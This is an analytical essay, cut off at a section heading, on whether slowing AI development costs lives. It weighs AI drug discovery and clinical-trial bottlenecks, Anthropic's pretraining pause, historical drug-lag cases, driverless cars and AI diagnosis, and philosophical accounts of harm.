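Better candidates would help too, because most drugs fail in trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. About 33 percent of those pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Then 25 to 30 percent pass phase 3, which compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients. At those rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all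 three phases. If AI could choose drugs well enough to double the phase 2 rate, about 13 would pass, without shortening any trials.

Testing more drug candidates also requires more patients, and Javorsky points out that patients can't be mass-produced. Companies also drop drugs that work. Her example is antibiotics, some discovered with AI, that did well in trials but never reached patients. Doctors save a new antibiotic for infections that resist the old ones, so few people take it, and the sales may not justify the cost of approval.

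Optimists often answer that Covid vaccines took less than a year. Javorsky replies that a Covid trial is unusually quick because people fall ill within 7 to 10 days of exposure, while a trial for cancer or Alzheimer's disease usually has to follow patients for five or six years. The vaccines also built on more than a decade of earlier work on mRNA. She thinks AI could shorten the slow trials by finding something in the blood that reliably shows early on whether a treatment is working.

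### Where AI has already made discoveries

AI is already multiplying discovery in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day.

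The month before, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published a proof that refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and they strengthened it. In one of these problems, called 3SUM, a computer looks for three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the work must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The discovery is remarkable, but for a list of a million numbers it saves only about 1 percent of the steps, and overheads would probably cancel out the saving. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

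Mathematics suits AI because a proof only has to be checked, and a computer can do that. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026) that AI is strongest where it can generate unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happens, as it can in chess and often in mathematics and coding. Cancer researchers have limited data and can't experiment freely on patients.

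Javorsky says that biology, unlike physics, has no basic rules that people could give an AI to reason from. She adds that computer chips covering the whole Earth could not simulate even a minute of a human body. That may be true, but an AI can sometimes predict something without simulating it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how each one folds. Javorsky's better point is that AlphaFold learned from a public database to which scientists had added protein structures for decades. No such database exists for much of human disease.

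In March 2026, Piper asked in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?* how powerful AI has to become before it starts to help science. She did not doubt that it already helped with coding and data analysis. But she also recalled the most exciting early evidence, a fraudulent paper by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials when they had an AI tool.

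In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026), Piper thinks that language models are good at tasks whose results people can verify, and that curing cancer involves many tasks whose results they can't. The mathematical results since then fit her view very well. Her claim is a little too strong for cancer research, since a trial does eventually show whether a drug works, but trials take years and are very expensive. An AI can make thousands of mistakes in an afternoon of mathematics and learn from them, while a cancer researcher may see only a few large trials finish in a decade.

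### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of November 18, 2026, no drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on a placebo. It also did better than Sotyktu, an existing pill, in a direct comparison, as Gardner reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

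Calling zasocitinib an AI discovery overstates AI's role. Nimbus Therapeutics combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its target was a protein researchers already knew about. Even the company's head of research dislikes the label. If the FDA approves the drug in March, that will be more than six years after Nimbus identified it in 2020. The rest of the process took about as long as in the example above, however quickly the software worked.

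Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a better test of the multiplier. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and AI proposed both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was short and split a small number of patients among several groups. A phase 3 trial of about 320 patients at 47 centers in China began in September 2026. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year, but the main results aren't expected until October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry. Much of the other two years will presumably go to recruiting patients.

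Generate Biomedicines is further along with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that the company says it "optimized using AI". It plans to enroll 786 people in each of two phase 3 trials and should have the main results in late 2028 or early 2029.

Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau adds that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues similarly found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40 percent had succeeded in phase 2, about the usual rate. The phase 2 figure came from about ten molecules, so it could easily change.

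The difference plausibly comes from how much data AI has to learn from. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, and chemists have large libraries of compounds known to be safe or harmful. Phase 2 depends on whether the drug acts on the right target in a sick person, which researchers know much less about. Javorsky says that more than 90 percent of the cancer treatments that work in mice fail in people. If AI raised only the phase 1 pass rate, from 70 to 90 percent, the number of drugs that passed every phase would rise by less than a third.

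An accelerationist can fairly object that this evidence is old, because the drugs now in late trials came from software of five or more years ago and today's models are far better. Nobody will know how good the drugs designed with the newer models are until the 2030s, so nobody can yet base a confident prediction of a tenfold increase in cures on trial results.

### Who sets the pace

Electric motors were available to factories in the 1880s, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something similar from AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still subject to the usual limits on how fast people adopt technology.

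In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may transform society. But they argue that human and organizational change will set the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They criticize people who think superintelligence would simply remove the obstacles, including many AI executives. The criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay lists the obstacles.

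They are equally critical of people who point out that clinical trials are slow but don't ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for example by replacing some experiments with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. This is the most practical suggestion in the debate. In the example of the 12-year drug, testing twice as fast saves 3.5 years with or without AI, while discovery ten times as fast saves 4.5. So someone who wants cures soon has almost as much reason to care about trials as about AI models, and many accelerationists also complain about drug regulators.

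Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Agents improve quickly, so this finding could soon be out of date. But a person chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and in medicine, choosing which of many possible causes of a disease to pursue is much of the job.

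Institutions can also change faster when people badly want them to. A regulator that might keep to its normal schedule for one promising Alzheimer's drug would probably come under enormous pressure to hire more staff and speed up if it had fifty to review. AI might therefore ease some bottlenecks indirectly, although researchers would still have to follow patients for years.

### Do cures need more powerful general AI?

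According to the separability objection, the AI that brings cures sooner might not be the kind that the accelerationist argument defends. When AI companies talk about curing disease, they are usually defending the race to build ever more powerful general models, which can write code, give advice, and design viruses as well as drugs. If specialized tools could deliver the cures, society could slow down the general models and lose little.

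Javorsky makes it forcefully. She thinks that the progress in medicine so far comes from scientists who train models for one purpose on carefully chosen data, and that AI companies borrow the credit for systems of a completely different kind. Her examples include software that predicts whether a drug will be toxic and software that tells surgeons whether they have removed all of a tumor. Another is software that reads mammograms. Demsas links to coverage of a trial in which such software contributed to a 12 percent fall in interval cancers, which are the ones that appear between screenings. Catching cancer early matters a lot. Demsas notes that nearly all patients with localized breast cancer survive five years, compared with about a third once it has spread. (Some of that gap is an illusion, because someone whose cancer doctors find earlier lives longer after the diagnosis even if treatment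 does nothing.)

Javorsky would spend more on data. The UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about two decades, collecting detailed scans and blood measurements, and researchers have begun to use ordinary machine learning on this data to predict diseases years in advance. She says the United States has no national collection of cancer genetics and scans that researchers can easily use. She compares the more than $540 billion that companies will put into building superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. This comparison doesn't show that AI is taking money from cancer research, because investors who pulled out of data centers might buy real estate instead.

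Pierson has more at stake than most people in this debate because she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before she published her essay. Amodei was once her mentor. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure for cancer, and she would cheer for more powerful AI if that were all it did. But she doubts a cure will come soon, and she points out that scientists have not made full use of the AI they already have. She would rather general AI arrived more slowly, so that people could prepare for its other effects.

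Her main example is Anthropic's release of its general model Fable 5 in June 2026. The company feared that someone might use it to make biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked most basic questions about biology. This made the model far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely. The more powerful a general model is, the more reason its maker has to restrict the knowledge that medical researchers need, a problem that doesn't arise with a tool that only reads mammograms.

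Pierson's willingness to wait is moving, but she can accept the risk only for herself. A patient with a year to live might reasonably choose differently.

Accelerationists have a good reply to the separability objection, which is that a method of invention is valuable because it is general. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver", and nobody knows in advance which specialized tool a cure will require. General models also help to build the specialized ones. Pierson's own students used to write code to analyze medical data and now describe what they want in plain English. AlphaFold, a popular example of a specialized tool, came from a company that aims to build general AI.

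General models sometimes outperform specialized ones. Vivek Subbiah, who runs early drug trials at a cancer research institute, reported in *General-Purpose Frontier LLMs Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools* that three general models beat two products designed for doctors. The general models did better on tests of medical knowledge, and physicians rated their answers to real clinical questions higher without knowing which system had written them. Answering a doctor's question is easier than finding a drug, but the result is a reason not to assume that specialized models are better. The major results of 2026 in mathematics also came from general models.

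The objection is strongest against the claim that slowing down general AI would deprive us of all the cures AI might bring. A limit on new general models would leave the existing ones in use, along with AlphaFold and the software that reads mammograms. Patients would lose only what the next general models could have added, and nobody has measured how much that is. Progress in mathematics is a reason to think it could be a lot, because a few more months of AI development led to solutions to problems that nobody had been able to solve. The evidence in medicine is much thinner. Nimbus identified zasocitinib two years before ChatGPT came out, and the drugs that researchers are designing with this year's models still have years of trials ahead of them.

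## How the cost of a delay is calculated

Most estimates of the cost of delaying AI start from the number of people who die in a day. Kelsey Piper put it at about 150,000 in *The Costs of Caution* (2023). She was responding to an objection she took seriously from Josh Cason, who had asked supporters of a moratorium on AI to think of terminally ill people who might not live until Christmas. Piper wrote that advanced enough medicine could prevent nearly all of those daily deaths, and that AI able to do everything scientists do might give the world hundreds of millions of medical researchers instead of tens of thousands. She argued that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI.

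Piper also counted the five million families who bury a young child each year, the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, and the animals on factory farms. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she believed faster AI might be their best chance of living beyond the next few years. She still wanted AI companies to go much more slowly, because she thought the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe was too high.

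*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. This matches recent United Nations estimates, while Piper's figure comes to about 55 million a year. Both figures include deaths from all causes and at all ages, so multiplying either by the length of a delay gives the number of deaths the delay would cause only if nobody would die once the AI arrived.

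### From days to deaths

A better calculation starts with how a benefit grows. For example, if a new treatment takes three years to reach everyone who needs it, the calculation compares what happens if the treatment arrives on time and if it arrives a year late.

| Year | Deaths averted, on time | Deaths averted, a year late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2031 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
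| 2032 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2033 and after | 3,000 a year | 3,000 a year | 0 |

The one-year delay results in 3,000 more deaths in total, because the treatment averts 3,000 deaths a year once it is in full use. The same rule holds for a curve of any shape, as long as the delay moves the whole curve and the curve eventually levels off.

To see why, let *a*(*t*) be the number of deaths a year that a technology averts, *t* years after its original arrival date. If it arrives *d* years late, the number becomes *a*(*t* − *d*), which is zero until year *d*. The total loss up to some later year *T* is

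∫(0 to *T*) *a*(*t*) d*t* − ∫(0 to *T*) *a*(*t* − *d*) d*t* = ∫(*T* − *d* to *T*) *a*(*t*) d*t*

The two curves have the same shape, so everything cancels except the last *d* years. If the curve has leveled off at *A* deaths a year by then, the loss is *d* × *A*.

This result partly supports the accelerationists' argument. A slow rollout postpones the loss but doesn't shrink it. If every cure needs seven years of trials, starting a year late still loses a full year of cures, but the loss comes seven years later than it would without trials. Applying a discount rate would reduce the loss somewhat because it comes later.

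The loss from a delay is limited, because researchers are also looking for cures without the AI. If they would have found a treatment three years after the AI did, delaying the AI by ten years would deprive patients of the treatment for only three. The treatment might also reach patients faster once it was found, if hospitals and regulators had used the extra time to prepare.

Two more numbers complete the formula. Pass-through, written *p*, is the share of a delay in AI development that turns into later arrival of a cure or service. It can be low if, for example, the cure would have waited in a queue for clinical trials anyway, which is one way a bottleneck affects the sum. The probability that the benefit comes at all is *q*. The expected number of deaths is then

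cost = *q* × *p* × *d* × *A*

If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, delaying a perfect treatment by two years results in 200,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. If instead a two-year delay to an AI model delays the treatment by only one year, and the AI has a 60 percent chance of ever producing the treatment, the expected number of deaths from the delay falls to 60,000.

### Anthropic's six weeks

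In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the company wanted time to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend). According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

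An accelerationist could say that this decision will kill over seven million people, based on 170,000 deaths a day. This estimate changes quickly as the assumptions become more realistic.

| Assumption added at each step | Calculation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths, and all 42 days pass through | 42 × 170,000 | 7.1 million |
| AI would eventually avert a fifth of deaths | 42 × 170,000 × 0.2 | 1.4 million |
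| Only 2.5 days pass through | 2.5 × 170,000 × 0.2 | 85,000 |
| The benefit has a 50 percent chance of coming at all | 2.5 × 170,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 42,500 |

The 2.5-day estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has put off only one training run, so its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

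Dangerous capabilities are different from cures, and nobody has estimated how many days this decision will delay any cure. The 2.5-day figure only illustrates how much the answer depends on pass-through. The true figure for medicine could be higher, or close to zero if a competitor's model would have made the same discoveries. Amodei notes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

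The assumption that AI will avert a fifth of deaths is just as uncertain. Amodei (2026) would probably consider it too low, since he predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If that meant averting half of all deaths, the 85,000 would become 212,500. Amodei has personal experience of a cure coming too late, as his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later.

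The real delay could be shorter than the announced 42 days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on an online forum, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the next stage as usual. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody at the company would probably expose it.

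Pass-through can also exceed 100 percent. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests these waits in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next.

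These results reverse the order given by multiplying days of delay by deaths per day, which would attribute a third as many deaths to a 14-day wait as to a six-week pause. If AI would avert a fifth of deaths and cures were delayed as long as superintelligence, the 14-day wait would lead to about 1.3 million deaths, 15 times as many as the pause. The exact ratio means little, since it compares delays to two different milestones. But Lifland also finds that the 14-day wait matters more than the pause if companies keep it up while AI is speeding up its own development. People who count deaths per day of delay may therefore be opposing the wrong policy.

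### Deaths or years of life

Deaths are an awkward unit because medicine can only postpone them. Suppose a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year gives each of them ten more years before they die of something else. The total number of deaths falls at first, but after about ten years the people it saved start to die too, and the total climbs back toward its old level. The cure is still adding a million years of life every year, but someone who looked only at the number of deaths might conclude that it had stopped working.

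Counting years of life, or QALYs, gives more weight to saving a child from malaria than to saving an 85-year-old from cancer. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth and rounding. Multiplying that figure by the number of deaths would overstate the years lost, because the people who die on a given day are much older and sicker than average.

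The larger uncertainty is what kind of medicine AI would bring. If each person saved lives ten more years, preventing the 85,000 deaths in the Anthropic example would add 850,000 years of life. Bostrom imagines that superintelligence would reverse aging and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. Preventing the same 85,000 deaths would then add 119 million years of life.

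Reversing aging would also change who loses most from a delay. An 85-year-old has fewer years to gain from ordinary medicine than a child does. Both could gain about the same number from rejuvenation, but the 85-year-old is much less likely to survive the wait. Bostrom therefore concludes that old and sick people should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people should.

### Drug lag

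Researchers have studied real delays in medicine since the 1970s. The drug lag is how much later an effective medicine reaches patients because of regulation. The classic research on it concerns one American law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Before the law, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. The amendments required companies to prove that the drug also worked, removed the time limit, and let the FDA regulate how companies tested drugs on people.

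*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated how many new drugs would have been introduced without the 1962 law. Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and the number of drugs already on it. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual number was about 16.

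Losing 25 drugs a year would matter little if they were useless, so Peltzman checked whether the law had kept out bad drugs in particular. If it had, doctors should have been less likely to give up on new drugs after 1962 than before, but they weren't. Committees in California and Illinois that decided which drugs their states would pay for were also no more likely to choose the newer ones. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have.

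One of Peltzman's tests was more favorable to the law. In the American Medical Association's reviews of new drugs, he found that 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20 percent) seemed ineffective or no better value than an alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70 (about 10 percent). He thought that this drop could be chance, and that the money wasted on bad drugs was in any case small compared with the value of the good ones.

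One reason for caution about Peltzman's main result is that the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. He attributes that fall to changes in the market, but his equation relies on only 15 years of data. A comparison with Britain supports his result. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain did in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a review critical of the agency, adds that a 1981 study by Wiggins, which used more years of data, also found that regulation had reduced the number of new drugs.

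The law probably kept good drugs from patients. But Peltzman measured the loss in dollars and left drug safety to a separate study, so nobody can calculate a number of deaths from his result.

Later estimates were more complete. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for meeting review deadlines. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, cites a study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, which found that the reform brought large benefits with little loss of safety. They estimated that faster access to drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to a loss of at most 56,000 years. This is a useful model for calculating the harm from a delay because it measures the benefits and harms of speed in the same unit. The estimate of the benefits is still indirect, since the researchers converted it from dollars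 instead of counting patients.

Mulligan also studied the Covid vaccines. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of his paper puts the cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone. He points out that some people waiting for an approved treatment take unproven remedies that the FDA doesn't regulate, so a complete account of delay should include the harm these do.

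Some of a regulator's delay is useful. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs and found that the FDA approved half of them when companies first submitted them. It approved another 71 on a later attempt, typically more than a year after the first rejection. Common problems included uncertainty about the right dose and results that differed between trials. Some patients waited longer for a drug that worked, but their doctors may also have learned the right dose because of the delay.

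### Beta-blockers and thalidomide

The most famous deaths from drug lag involve beta-blockers, which slow the heart and can prevent a second heart attack. British doctors had several of them, as well as other heart medicines, years before American doctors did. From 1963 to 1973 the United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who did much of the early research on these differences, compared the two countries in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974) and judged that Britain's more permissive policy had been better for patients on balance.

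The FDA held back some beta-blockers because of a possible cancer risk and asked for long animal studies. According to Econlib, critics thought this indefensible because by one estimate the drugs would save at least 10,000 lives a year. In 1981 the agency approved a beta-blocker for heart attack survivors and said it might save up to 17,000 lives a year. From that figure, the Patriot Post (2011), a conservative outlet, estimated that the delay had caused as many as 100,000 deaths, which is about six years at 17,000 a year.

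This is *d* × *A* without the other terms. The figure of 100,000 deaths depends on the assumption that American doctors would have known in the mid-1970s to give the drugs to heart attack survivors. But the most convincing evidence, from a large Norwegian trial of the beta-blocker timolol, appeared only in 1981, and the FDA approved timolol for this use later that year. American doctors had also been able to prescribe propranolol, another beta-blocker, since the late 1960s. There was promising evidence before 1981, so the lag surely did cause some deaths, but probably far fewer than 100,000.

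Wardell's own estimate of 10,000 lives a year was for practolol, a beta-blocker popular in Britain. Its maker had to withdraw it from general use in the mid-1970s because it damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous scarring inside the abdomen. Practolol may well have saved more people than it hurt, but anyone who blames the FDA for the deaths practolol would have prevented should also credit the agency with sparing Americans these injuries.

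With thalidomide, by contrast, a delay prevented a disaster. Doctors in Europe gave it to pregnant women for nausea and sleeplessness, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. A company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. By the end of 1961, German doctors had connected the drug to the malformations, and a delay of little more than a year had spared Americans most of the harm. In the formula, *A* was negative, but nobody knew it when the delay began.

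People often cite thalidomide in defense of the 1962 law. Peltzman points out that the FDA kept the drug off the market under the older law, which already required proof of safety. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, go further. They argue that the new law would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the tragedy and that, by keeping useful drugs from patients, it has caused more deaths than thalidomide did. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have helped, since thalidomide did help people sleep. But they are a little unfair to the rest of the law. The company had given thalidomide to American doctors as an experiment, and the law tightened the rules for such experiments.

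The thalidomide case is a good argument for testing a product's safety before people use it. It is a weaker argument for any particular length of delay, because a year of questions was enough in that case.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a more direct test because researchers can count their crashes and those of human drivers on the same roads. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how safe driverless cars should be before the public may use them. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

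The early policy puts worse cars on the road, so some people will die in crashes that better cars would have prevented. But the cars start to prevent crashes sooner, and they improve faster because their makers learn from more driving. Kalra and Groves ran their model under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. In the model, waiting never saved lives over the long term. At best it made little difference, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

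The figure of half a million is a model's estimate. Much of it depends on the assumption that experience on the road makes the cars safer, and on the public's patience with cars that still kill people. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year. An early launch that ends this way can delay the benefit.

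Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 127 million miles in several American cities by September 2025. Waymo calculates that they had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. This is far better than the 10 percent improvement that RAND's early policy would have required before allowing the cars on the roads.

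If every car in America were this safe and deaths fell by 80 percent, driverless cars would prevent 32,000 deaths a year. By the formula, each year of delay would then lead to 32,000 more deaths, although most of them would occur while people were still adopting the cars.

Waymo's record doesn't yet show that deaths would fall that much. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of ordinary driving would typically involve only one or two deaths, far too few to tell whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The cars also drive mostly in cities with mild weather, and Waymo makes the comparison itself, although it publishes the data for others to check. Still, the evidence on injuries is strong, and a city that bans these cars today is probably allowing some preventable serious injuries.

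### Diagnosis by AI

The lack of AI in medical diagnosis may already be causing deaths. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses illnesses by asking questions and ordering tests. The system and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed the same simulated patients. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the physicians, who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

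A difference of 33 percentage points on ordinary emergencies is very large. A 2023 study by David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that about 371,000 people a year die after a wrong diagnosis in the United States. Multiplying the two figures gives more than 120,000 deaths for each year that hospitals don't use the system, but this assumes that the system would prevent 33% of the 371,000 deaths.

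The multiplication doesn't work, because tests on simulated patients don't measure how many deaths a correct diagnosis prevents. A correct diagnosis saves someone only if it comes in time and leads to a different treatment that works. Many patients who are misdiagnosed at first also get the right diagnosis a day later, when a test comes back or a colleague takes another look. Simulated patients answer every question from a written record, but real patients may be confused, frightened or unconscious. Each test case also has a known answer, while many people who go to a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them. A system that is very good at finding rare diseases might send some of them for needless and risky procedures.

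The study is good evidence that AI can reason about a case better than many doctors, but weak evidence about how many deaths it would prevent. A hospital could find out by giving the system to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This trial would be much faster than most drug trials because emergency patients often recover or die within weeks. Patients who want a second opinion from AI don't need to wait for the results.

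### Which entries are measured

The calculation for a drug or a driverless car can rely largely on measurements because people have already used the product somewhere, but the calculation for cures that future AI might find relies mostly on forecasts.

| Entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Deaths per day | Death records and population estimates |
| Length of the delay | A company's or government's announcement, then the calendar |
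| Pass-through | Models of AI development, none of which includes cures |
| Share of deaths AI would avert | Forecast |
| Chance that the benefit comes at all | Judgment |
| Years of life gained per death averted | Trials for existing treatments, forecast for the rest |

For Anthropic's six-week pause, a skeptic might suppose that AI will eventually avert 1 percent of deaths, that the pause delays this benefit by 2.5 days, and that the benefit has a 50 percent chance of coming at all. The pause would then lead to about 2,100 deaths. An optimist who is certain that AI will avert 80 percent of deaths, and thinks the pause delays this benefit by the full 42 days, would get 5.7 million, about 2,700 times as many. By comparison, Piper's and Bostrom's figures for deaths per day differ by only 13 percent.

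## Whether causing a delay harms or kills anyone

Multiplying a delay by a death rate gives a number of deaths, but it doesn't show that anyone killed those people. Andreessen makes that further claim in his manifesto. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that when people die because someone stopped an AI that could have saved them, this is "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline applied the line to AI regulation, but it also applies to a company that shelves its own model, since that too stops an AI from existing.

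Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people are, but a rule can slow medicine unintentionally. For example, Anthropic hindered cancer researchers when it blocked biology questions to keep people from making weapons. Fortune also asked about the lives that AI could end, and that question matters much more.

Andreessen's accusation combines three claims: that people who die waiting for a cure suffer a loss, that the delay harms them, and that whoever caused the delay kills them or at least wrongs them. Almost nobody disputes the loss. If a woman dies of cancer at 60 when a treatment would have kept her alive until 85, she loses 25 years, no matter why the treatment was late.

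Murder is the wrong word for most delays because it usually requires an intention to kill, or recklessness so extreme that courts treat it as equivalent. A lawmaker who votes for two years of safety tests normally has neither. But people can also kill without meaning to, as when a driver accidentally runs someone over, so causing a delay might still be killing even when it isn't murder.

### Harm as a comparison

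Many philosophers define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On the counterfactual comparative account, which *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) calls a main contender, an event harms you if your life goes worse with it than it would have gone without it, and the size of the harm is the difference between the two.

Suppose a law delayed the woman's cancer treatment and she lost 25 years of life, each of which would have had a weight of 0.8. The law then harmed her by 20 QALYs, as much as a poisoner who shortened her life by the same amount. If the treatment works in 60 percent of patients, the expected harm is 12 QALYs, and nobody will know whether it would have saved her. On this account, Andreessen is right that delays harm patients.

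Unfortunately, on this account, harm is almost everywhere. In the standard example, Batman does not give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him, which is absurd. It also implies that a biochemist who retires a year before she would have found the treatment harms the cancer patient by 20 QALYs, and so does a gifted student who went to law school instead of studying biology. If both harm the patient as much as the lawmakers do, the harm is no reason to single out the lawmakers.

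The account has the opposite problem, counting too little as harm, when a backup cause would have produced the same result. If one assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot, the victim would have died anyway, so the account seems to imply that the first assassin did him no harm. Likewise, it seems to imply that if Congress delays a treatment by two years, and a shortage of computer chips would have delayed it just as long, the law harms no patients.

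The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's claim that progress will happen somewhere anyway. If another country's cures would reach American patients just as soon, an American delay would not harm those patients.

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists both problems among five serious objections to the account. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, proposes repairing it by judging an act only against the alternatives that are relevant in the situation. When a legislature votes on a testing rule, rejecting the rule is a relevant alternative, but a student choosing a career is not deciding what happens to a particular cancer patient. A repaired account might therefore treat the rule as a harm but not the student's choice.

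Other repairs count a missing benefit as a harm only if somebody had a duty to provide it, or only if somebody made the loss happen rather than allowing it. To show that a delay is harmful under these repairs, one must not only compare two outcomes but also know what lawmakers owe to patients, or whether a ban makes deaths happen.

### Killing and letting die

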